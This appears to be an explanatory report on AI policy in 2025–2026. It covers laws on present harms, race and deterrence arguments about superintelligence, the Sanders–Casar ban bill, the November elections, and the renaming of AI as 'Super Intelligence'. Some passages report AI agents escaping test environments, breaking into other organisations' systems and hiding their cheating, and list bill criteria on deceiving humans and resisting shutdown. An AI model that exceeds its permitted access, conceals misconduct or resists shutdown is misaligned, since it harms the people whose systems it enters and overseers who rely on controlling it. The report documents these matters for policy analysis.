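|---|---|---|
| California | Makers of companion chatbots must have a procedure for suicidal users, and people whom a breach harms can sue (October 2025) | The largest developers must publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents (September 2025) |
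| New York | Sellers must disclose when an algorithm uses personal data to set a price, and companion chatbots must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts (May 2025) | The RAISE Act imposes safety and reporting duties on large developers from January 2027 (signed December 2025) |
| US Congress | The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones (May 2025) | No comparable law in 2025 |
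| European Union | A 2026 amendment bans AI-made intimate images of people without their consent, but postpones duties on high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027 or later | Duties on general-purpose models, which legislators adopted in 2024, have applied since August 2025 |

This record does not fit a simple version of displacement, in which legislators who take up frontier models neglect everything else. Congress acted on a present harm but not on frontier models. Swoboda and colleagues describe a similar pattern in California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

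A narrower version of the displacement claim is easier to defend. The rules on present harms that have passed mostly address particular abuses, while broader protections from automated decisions have made less progress. Two weeks after signing the frontier law, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required human review when employers used software to discipline or dismiss workers. The European Union likewise kept its rules for general-purpose models on schedule but delayed those for high-risk uses.

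Attention to superintelligence probably explains little of this. Newsom objected that the workers' bill would burden employers who used even innocuous tools, and the European Commission argued that technical standards were not ready. Businesses have reason to lobby against such rules whatever anyone thinks about the risk of extinction. Colorado postponed its law against algorithmic discrimination in August 2025, although it had passed no law on frontier models. Better evidence of displacement would be a bill on present harms that failed because a committee had used up its time on frontier models.

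### AlgorithmWatch's case, and who gains

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated decision-making. The paper argues for different priorities, and its case does not depend on proving that attention to superintelligence displaces other concerns. It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to treating superintelligence as inevitable. It argues that once people assume superintelligence is coming, they ask how to align it with human values and stop asking what kinds of AI they want, who should build them and under what limits.

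Loi and colleagues' other main criticism is of the arithmetic of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If a trillion people could live in the future, a policy that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average. Hardly any measure against discrimination could match that number, even though the one-in-a-million figure is a guess. They conclude that work on near-term accountability and long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but not while one side uses a method that always gives the other less weight.

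This is a fair objection to longtermism, but many people who fear superintelligence do not need longtermism to justify their concern. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade can make preventing that a priority for the sake of people alive today. Loi and colleagues would reply that the 10 per cent is also a guess. That is true, but a government has to guess, because ignoring the risk amounts to treating it as very small.

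AlgorithmWatch wants more attention to the balance of power between companies, governments and affected communities. Its work includes tools for assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights, tests of chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation, and investigations of data centres and of conditions for the workers who train AI. Loi and colleagues also suggest that rights violations could weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against larger threats, though they admit that this needs more research. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that present harms can magnify existential risks. If so, someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to work on some present harms.

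Loi and colleagues add that a focus on the distant future suits AI companies. They argue that companies keep their profits if superintelligence stays under control, and that profits no longer matter if it kills everyone. Funding safety research also lets companies appear responsible while they avoid accountability for what their products do now. Nature's editorial had argued that talk of doomsday also encourages countries to race to develop AI and lets a small group of executives dominate the debate on regulation.

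Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of this. They argue that ChatGPT explains the surge of investment better than fear of extinction does, and that executives were powerful in policy debates long before anyone discussed superintelligence. Industries such as tobacco and energy usually played down the dangers of their products, and exaggerating a danger would be a risky way to avoid regulation because it gives legislators a reason to regulate.

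Companies' behaviour since then supports both sides to some extent. In November 2025 a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act as its first target. Its backers evidently did not think a law about future risks would help them. But a frontier law can still cost industry less than a law about present uses of AI. Publishing a safety plan costs a developer little if it has already written one, while a duty to review automated dismissals would affect every employer that buys the software. Industry gains from this difference only if legislators pass the frontier law instead of the other one, and the record in California and New York does not show that they did.

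### Measures that serve both concerns

Several measures would help with both present harms and the risks of superintelligence. An outside auditor with access to a model can test whether it marks down women's job applications and whether it will help somebody make a pathogen. An office that collects incident reports can record both a wrongful arrest and an agent's escape from its test environment. Liability may be the most neutral measure, because a court does not need to decide whether a harm is an ethics or a safety issue. A 2025 California law bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the system acted autonomously. The rule would apply equally to a biased hiring tool and a runaway agent.

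Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. They also suggest using interpretability methods from safety research to audit systems for bias. Companies could also extend their safety policies to cover discrimination. According to Silva and Oduro, most of these policies do not treat discrimination as a reason to stop or change a release, but under Nvidia's, an independent ethics committee reviews "unlawful discrimination at scale".

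The two concerns conflict when a remedy for one worsens the other or does nothing for it. Silva and Oduro list studies in which filters for toxic language, and training meant to align a model, harmed speakers of African American English. Researchers who study bias often want developers to release their models so that outsiders can examine them, while people worried about misuse may want access to those models restricted. Monitoring users for signs that they are building a weapon also means reading private conversations. Swoboda and colleagues accept that removing bias from training data, a sensible priority for present harms, might do nothing to control a superintelligence.

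Legislators also have to decide which systems a law covers. Laws on frontier AI define the models they cover mainly by the compute used to train them, which is a rough guide to how dangerous the models might become. A program that rejects tenants or sets prison sentences may need very little compute, so an audit law with a high compute threshold would not cover it. A law that applied to every consequential use would cover such programs, but could miss a powerful model that its developer had not yet released.

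## How expected AGI and superintelligence enter government policy

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Trump may have meant AI in general, since he had decided to stop calling it "artificial". But even among people who use the word in its usual sense, some want their country to build superintelligence first or to avoid rules that would slow it down, while others want to prohibit it.

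### The same forecast, opposite policies

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) argues that AGI can justify any policy because the stories about it are contradictory, and anything follows from a contradiction. One of his examples is the last book by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and his co-authors. They expected that AI would leave leaders unable to trust even their best intelligence, but also that it would let machines kill people with very little uncertainty. Lindsay, who studies war and technology, adds that defence contractors benefit from talk of China winning the AI race.

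People who expect superintelligence can also reason consistently to opposite policies, because they may disagree about whether its makers could control it. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race to build it or hold back. If neither builds it, each gets 40 points. If one builds it and keeps control, that country gets 100 and its rival gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of building it first. If the builder loses control, both countries get −100. The table shows one country's average score, using these invented numbers.

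| What the two countries do | 10 per cent chance of losing control | 40 per cent chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 40 | 40 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 80 | 20 |
| Both race | 35 | −10 |
| It holds back and its rival races | −10 | −40 |

If the chance of losing control is 10 per cent, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both countries would be slightly better off if neither raced. At 40 per cent, a country does better to hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, and to race if it doesn't. The change from the first situation to the second happens at 30 per cent, or at about 5 per cent if losing control means losing 1,000 points instead of 100.

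So an official who wants a race and a campaigner who wants a treaty may agree on when superintelligence will arrive but disagree about the chance of losing control, how bad that would be, or whether inspectors could catch a cheating rival. Someone who expects every large country to have superintelligence within a year of the first would reject the 100 points and most of the reason to race.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

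In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first recommendation in the commission's annual report. The executive branch would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project its highest priority rating, which moves orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power.

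The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half of this definition describes AGI and the second half describes superintelligence, so the head of the programme could not tell from it when to stop. The original Manhattan Project had a clearer goal. Its scientists knew what an atomic bomb had to do, and a test in New Mexico showed that they had built one.

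American companies probably did not lack money. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $30 billion today, which is a small fraction of what the largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. The government's closest equivalent so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, but it aims to use AI for scientific research.

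A 2025 U.S. Senate bill proposed a more modest step for the Pentagon, a steering committee to study AGI. The committee would report to Congress and close at the end of 2027. The bill defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. This definition is also loose, but that matters less for a study group than for a construction project.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, accepts that superintelligence could give a country decisive power but argues against a US Manhattan Project to build it. If the United States kept control of a superintelligence, it could dominate its rivals, and if it lost control, everyone might die. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project before it succeeded. They could easily see a huge desert complex from space, and could steal its secrets, sabotage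 its training runs or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

They expect these threats to produce a stand-off they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each country holds back because it knows the others would sabotage any bid for dominance. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to make more chips at home so that the supply does not depend on Taiwan. In the invented example, with a 10 per cent chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 80 points and holding back together is worth 40. If a sabotaged programme is worth nothing, a country would stop preferring to race alone only if it thought sabotage had at least a 50 per cent chance of succeeding.

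Threatening to attack AI training sites may not be a workable way to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected in 2025 that companies can spread training over many sites, and that governments haven't agreed on what would justify an attack. Seismometers around the world can detect a nuclear test, but a training run that leads to superintelligence might look much like one that leads to a slightly better chatbot. Governments would therefore have to choose between waiting for proof, which may leave them too late to act, and attacking without it, which may start a war over a routine upgrade.

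### Is China racing for AGI?

The commission assumed in its proposal that China was also pursuing AGI. Helberg said that China was racing towards it, but the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission's report offered little evidence of this.

China's published policy mostly concerns the use of AI. A 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets, including more than 70 per cent for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, but no date for AGI. In 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to what translators often render as "artificial general intelligence", but the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* describes Chinese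 policy as a state-led industrial strategy that treats AI as a tool for modernising the economy and keeping society stable.

Other evidence points to Chinese interest in AGI. DeepSeek wants to build it, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to artificial superintelligence. Beijing's city government supports an institute devoted to general AI. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argue that Chinese researchers pursue AGI by several routes, including methods modelled on the brain, and that Americans who look only for huge language models may miss the other routes. A secret state programme is also possible, though data centres as large as the biggest American ones would be hard to hide.

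China therefore appears to be competing with the United States in AI without a published national project to reach AGI first. If American officials act as though China has such a project, they may persuade Chinese officials to start one.

American policy doesn't consistently follow the race framing either. If a government thought the first country to build superintelligence would win everything, it should be very reluctant to sell its rival the chips to build it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China, though none had shipped. Officials have argued that such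 sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which is a sensible aim in a long competition for customers but an odd one in a short race with only one winner.

### The case for lighter rules

Opponents of new AI rules disagree about whether superintelligence is coming. Some expect it and think regulation would let China build it first. Others think it isn't coming, at least not suddenly, and that governments don't need to prepare for it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took the second position in August 2025, when he wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong because no company had left the others behind. He also wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Because people with opposite forecasts support the same policy, other factors probably explain it better, such as companies' wish to avoid the cost of following fifty sets of state rules.

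Most of the fight in Washington has been over pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with laws he considered onerous. The order described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. Neither that argument nor the push for a single national rulebook requires expecting AGI. A government could make the same argument about chips or batteries, and it could want uniform rules even if AI never improved.

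Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, makes the case against new restrictions more fully. He argues that if an AI system commits fraud or breaks into a network, prosecutors can apply existing laws, and legislators can fill any gaps with narrow rules. He also argues that China would ignore a ban, while the United States would lose the models it needs to defend its networks. His first argument works well for harms that a court can put right afterwards, but it doesn't address the fear of a disaster that no court would survive.

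On 29 September 2026 Trump, who favours "self-policing", and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), its main measures are safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and it leaves open the possibility of future regulation. "Super Intelligence" in the title is the executive branch's new name for AI in general under Executive Order 14434, and a voluntary agreement among six companies hardly needs a legal definition of superintelligence.

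Outsiders can criticise signatories for falling short of the accord, but they cannot force them to meet it. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants the law to require audits of every frontier developer, told the news agency that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If a company can decline to hire an auditor, audits are a weak protection when people would need them most, which is when the company is close to a breakthrough and thinks a competitor is closer.

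Congress has still not decided whether federal AI law should pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal safety bill, to override only state laws weaker than itself. States could then pass stricter laws than the federal one, which is the opposite of what the House voted for in 2025.

### Prohibition

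The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably. The argument for a prohibition is that a mistake might be irreversible, so the burden of proof should fall on those who want to build superintelligence.

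Neither condition, public support or scientific consensus on safety, has a defined measure. A poll could test public support if somebody chose a threshold. Scientific consensus is harder to test because researchers would have to agree that a machine is safe before anyone has built one like it, based on experiments with weaker systems that might behave differently.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September 2026, describes a proposed law that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would dissolve it. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building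 superintelligence.

Some people inside the industry support the ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, said that the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper said the bill was unlikely to pass in Congress, which Republicans then controlled. Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, said he preferred a more measured approach, though he praised the bill's sponsors for taking the subject seriously.

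### Could a regulator apply the definitions?

Raus objects that nobody has a technical or legal definition of superintelligence. Several definitions exist, but most would be hard to enforce. By comparison, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate, would require testing instead of a ban. It applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the legislative summary site Congress Docket.

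| Source of the definition | What it covers | Could a regulator apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Only very late, because a single important task on which people still win would exempt a system |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so | Yes, but it may cover models already on sale |
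| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" | Only with an official list of domains and a decision about which humans to compare |
| Sanders and Casar, alternative test | AI with enough capability to destroy or disempower humanity | Not by direct testing, so the regulator would have to rely on a prediction |
| Hawley's bill | AI trained with more than 10^26 operations | Yes, from records of chips and training time |

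Sanders and Casar made their definition harder to meet in the three weeks between the announcement and the bill, as a comparison with Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* shows. The first version required only that a system match people in a broad range of tasks. GPT-6 Astra arguably does so already, given its results in research mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games. The second version avoids this problem but doesn't specify what counts as "most domains", much as Müller and Bostrom didn't specify what counts as "most professions" in their survey.

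The bill also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. A regulator can test for some of these. To assess help with weapons design, for example, it could give two groups of volunteers the same harmless laboratory task, let one group use the model and measure how much better that group does. But the deception criterion could cover almost any chatbot, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie. The Reason column *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would prohibit.

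Lawyers have also read the bill differently from its sponsors. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives the bill's definition of superintelligence as the ability to accelerate AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down, among other criteria. Those criteria sound like the precursors to superintelligence, and under that reading the models that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 would already meet part of the definition.

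Supporters of a ban can reply that Congress often writes a vague standard and leaves an agency to fill in the details. A drug must be "safe and effective", for example, and the Food and Drug Administration decides what trials will show that. The Sanders–Casar bill would set up a department with scientific advisers who could do the same for AI. This is a good answer for licences, but a weaker one for a crime that carries 20 years in prison, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

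Hawley's threshold of 10^26 operations is easy to check. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 50,000 chips reach it in about 58 days, and a data centre of that size has electricity bills and delivery records. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked, used the same number. Because compute is only a rough guide to danger, Hawley's bill uses the threshold only to decide which models the government should test. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that the bill defines superintelligence separately, by autonomy, cognitive performance and the potential to modify itself to escape human control. Inspecting models above a measurable threshold and then judging the findings looks more workable than asking a developer to know in advance whether its next model will be illegal.

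### A forecast in a European budget speech

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the European Union's budget that when governments negotiated the current one, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected this in 2026. She argued that a seven-year budget should be flexible enough to cope with surprises.

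The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the forecast. The Commission pointed to statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, whose companies sell AI models or chips. In November more than seventy scientists wrote to von der Leyen asking her to retract the claim. They said the executives' statements were marketing driven by profit and ideology, and that she had lent them the authority of her office.

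The scientists were right about the sources. Von der Leyen had also compared two kinds of forecast. A date around 2050 is close to the median in surveys of AI researchers, while 2026 came from a few executives. Much of the 24-year change may therefore have come from her switching sources. It is less clear whether the prediction was wrong, because she did not define "approach human reasoning". A defender could now point to Astra's mathematics, and a critic to the jobs that AI still can't do.

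The forecast probably did not change the budget, since a pandemic and the war in Ukraine had already given the Commission strong reasons to want flexibility. The case is more useful as a record of how company forecasts reach official speeches, because the Commission itself identified its source for the date.

### Do these stories narrow the choices?

Oldenburg and Papyshev studied the influence of such stories more broadly in a paper for the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). They chose one manifesto from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represented people who fear extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen represented those who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented critics of present harms. They asked what future each manifesto describes, who gains and loses, what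 role science plays, and whether people can change course.

Oldenburg and Papyshev found that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all present the future as more or less fixed unless readers adopt the remedy each proposes. MIRI expects catastrophe without a global "off switch", Andreessen expects stagnation if governments restrain markets, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities take control of research. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that this all-or-nothing structure leaves less room for ordinary measures, such as monitoring how a system performs and adjusting the rules. They see traces of the same structure in policy, including Biden's compute threshold and a 2025 order in which Trump promised to retain American leadership in AI.

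The method can show what the manifestos have in common, but not whether they changed any law. Oldenburg and Papyshev concede that they don't know how the ideas reach policymakers, and they leave that question to future interviews. Manifestos are also written to be uncompromising, so studying only manifestos will make each camp look more rigid than it is. The paper's test for determinism is broad too. Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in the European Union's AI Act because the law sorts uses of AI into risk categories in advance, but most safety laws do something similar. Their account of Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies both loss of control and present harms, suggests that a government can listen to more than one camp.

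The claim that stories about AGI and superintelligence leave little room for moderate policies fits American politics in 2026 poorly. By November members of Congress had proposed independent audits, compulsory shutdown switches, liability for hacking, disclosure of data centres' energy use and a ban on superintelligence, and most of these proposals are moderate. The claim fits the administration better, since Trump has described the choice as one between encouraging AI and stifling it.

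### Rogue agents, electricity bills and the November elections

In the elections of 3 November 2026, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. These voters may have been responding to talk of superintelligence, to the attacks that AI agents carried out that summer, or to the cost of data centres.

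The poll cannot separate them, because it asked about AI and data centres together. A voter worried about extinction and a voter worried about her electricity bill could give the same answer. But voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which is good evidence that the buildings themselves mattered. Somebody who has never heard of superintelligence can object to a noisy neighbour that uses a lot of power and water. (The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections too, whatever the issue.)

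The attacks influenced legislators. Senator Sanders's office gave them as the reason for his bill, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The office cited OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, Claude models that reached three organisations' real systems during tests, and a Meta model that hacked another company after a mistake in its test set-up. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties cited escaped agents when they urged their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight.

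But the attacks cannot explain why Sanders became interested in superintelligence, because he was already citing warnings about it months earlier. In March 2026 he introduced a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the Statement on Superintelligence among the reasons for the moratorium. The attack on Hugging Face came four months after he introduced the bill, and the attacks then gave him real events to point to.

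People used the same events to support different policies, depending on what they already expected. Raus took the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to give businesses better cyberdefences, while Sanders took it as a sign that companies were losing control of machines that would soon be smarter than people. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the agents had tried to hide their cheating, which is more relevant to Sanders's argument than to Raus's.

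The new Congress's agenda offers a better test of whether expectations of superintelligence are shaping policy. If a proposal would make sense to someone who never expected superintelligence, the attacks or the data centres may be enough to explain it.

| Proposal | What it would do | Does it make sense without expecting superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced development | No, apart from some of the precursors |
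| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Mostly no |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports, and allow emergency suspension of a model | Yes, though the power to suspend is easier to justify with it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down | Yes; the summer's attacks are reason enough |
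| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | Let people sue over hacking by AI agents | Yes |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Protect electricity customers from costs that data centres create, among other things | Yes |

By this test, most of the agenda doesn't depend on the idea of superintelligence. Crowell & Moring report a floor vote on only the last of these bills, which deals with permits and energy. The Senate advanced it by 73 votes to 25 on 9 November. The firm also expects bills on workers' welfare, civil rights and cybersecurity, most of which could have been written about the AI of 2024.

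Talk of superintelligence seems to have had more effect on the more ambitious proposals. Without it, it is hard to see why legislators would try to prohibit a machine that doesn't yet exist, or single out recursive self-improvement. Proposals to regulate recursive self-improvement are also spreading beyond the bans on superintelligence. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for it, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban it. Part of the reason is that AI has become more capable, and Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much of their research it does. Legislators could regulate AI's role in that research simply because it is risky, but the companies had for years described it as the route to superintelligence.

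The coalitions also overlap. Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and Axios reports that he shares Sanders's opposition to data centres. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and for a pause on AI development. His voters could have supported him for either reason, and a survey with separate questions about each would provide better evidence than the exit poll does.

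## The United States government's renaming of AI as Super Intelligence

The effects of talk about superintelligence are hard to separate from those of progress in AI. On 29 September 2026, however, President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where it would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Because the order changed the name but not the technology, it gives researchers an unusually good opportunity to measure the effect of a name, although other events that autumn may complicate the measurement.

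### From a poll to an executive order

Ten days before the order, Trump asked his followers on his social network, Truth Social, to choose between "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". He used none of them, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. He announced "Super Intelligence" in his speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a passage from the same speech in which he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

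Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", followed a week later, on the day of the voluntary White House accord with six companies. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office. Their task is to keep America ahead in Super Intelligence. The term means AI in general under the order, so the Force's name gives it no particular duty to prepare for machines that surpass people.

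### What the order requires

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the order in full. As far as the law permits, agencies must use the new terms in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy papers and other executive-branch documents that are not statutes. They do not have to rewrite old regulations, presidential actions, contracts or grants. The order also commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting", but does not define "acknowledge".

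The order binds only federal agencies. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that it changes no statute, puts no duty on private parties and contains no penalty. When the Food and Drug Administration adopted the new terms on 16 November, it said that people who submit information to it had no new obligations.

Trump's own statements have gone further. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY", though he named no penalty. On 27 October he promised to ban the term in "all relevant documents, and everything else".

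### One label, two meanings

For now, Super Intelligence has the same legal definition as artificial intelligence in title 15, section 9401(3) of the United States Code. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the section covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. Such a system takes in information about its surroundings, turns it into a model through automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options.

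Even very simple software fits this definition. A veterans' hospital where too many patients miss their appointments might buy a program that learns from several years of records how a patient's distance from the hospital, past attendance and appointment time affect the chance of a missed visit. Every afternoon the program estimates that chance for each of the next day's patients, and a clerk phones anyone above 30 percent. The hospital has set an objective, the program has built a model automatically, and its predictions change what the clerk does. Under the order this program is Super Intelligence, although it can do nothing else and a statistician could have built something like it decades ago.

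The bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar instead targets AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, which is much closer to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

| System | Super Intelligence under the order? | Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's appointment program | Yes | No |
| A chatbot of 2026 that writes software and answers questions | Yes | No, though it beats most people at some tasks |
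| A hypothetical machine that greatly surpasses people in almost every field | Yes | Yes |

"Super Intelligence", the government's name for AI, sounds the same as "superintelligence" and differs in print only by a space and two capital letters. In early November, Trump said he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", while Sanders and Casar wanted to prohibit superintelligence. Trump was encouraging states to welcome the AI industry for the money it brings, and a person could agree with him about that and still support the ban. But someone who heard both positions on the radio would reasonably conclude that the politicians were arguing about the same technology.

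The order mixes the two meanings. Its opening section justifies the name by citing what "today's frontier systems" can do, but its definition also covers the hospital's program. As Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* soon after the UN speech, "super intelligence" was already a term of art. Trump's earlier renamings did not have this problem. When he ordered agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America, nobody was using that name for a different gulf.

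### The missing definition

The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to send Trump a proposed legal definition that reflects the abilities described in the order's opening section. Kratsios must also say whether it should modify, expand or replace the current definition of AI, and which statutes Congress would need to amend to match. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* names the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the CHIPS and Science Act as likely candidates.

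The deadline fell on 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Brit Hume Slaps Down Trump's SI Mandate*. The administration does not appear to have published a definition by early December, but Kratsios may have delivered one privately, since the order does not require publication.

Only Congress can put a new definition into law, and the definition it chooses could matter more than the label. If Congress only changed the name, every law that now covers AI would still cover the hospital's program. But a definition based on the order's opening section, which describes systems that "amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity", would probably exclude the program. It could also exclude simple software that screens tenants or benefit claims, so any law that used the definition would stop applying to some of the systems behind present harms. Courts would also need a way to decide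 whether a system had unlocked a new form of creativity.

Such a definition would be hard to pass anyway, since Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Crowell & Moring expect divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

### Who took up the name

Federal agencies have mostly complied. 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic, reports that the Departments of Energy, Labor and Homeland Security had rewritten their websites, though traces of the old name remained. The Pentagon renamed its AI office in November. Immigration and Customs Enforcement began describing surveillance technology in its tenders as "SI-powered", according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की जगह ‘सुपर इंटेलिजेंस’*.

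Speech has changed more slowly than documents. Amar Ujala describes researchers at the Pentagon and the national laboratories who still say "AI" and then hesitantly correct themselves. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trump have both used the old term by accident, Trump in an October interview. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order on a web page whose menu had the heading "Lead the World in AI".

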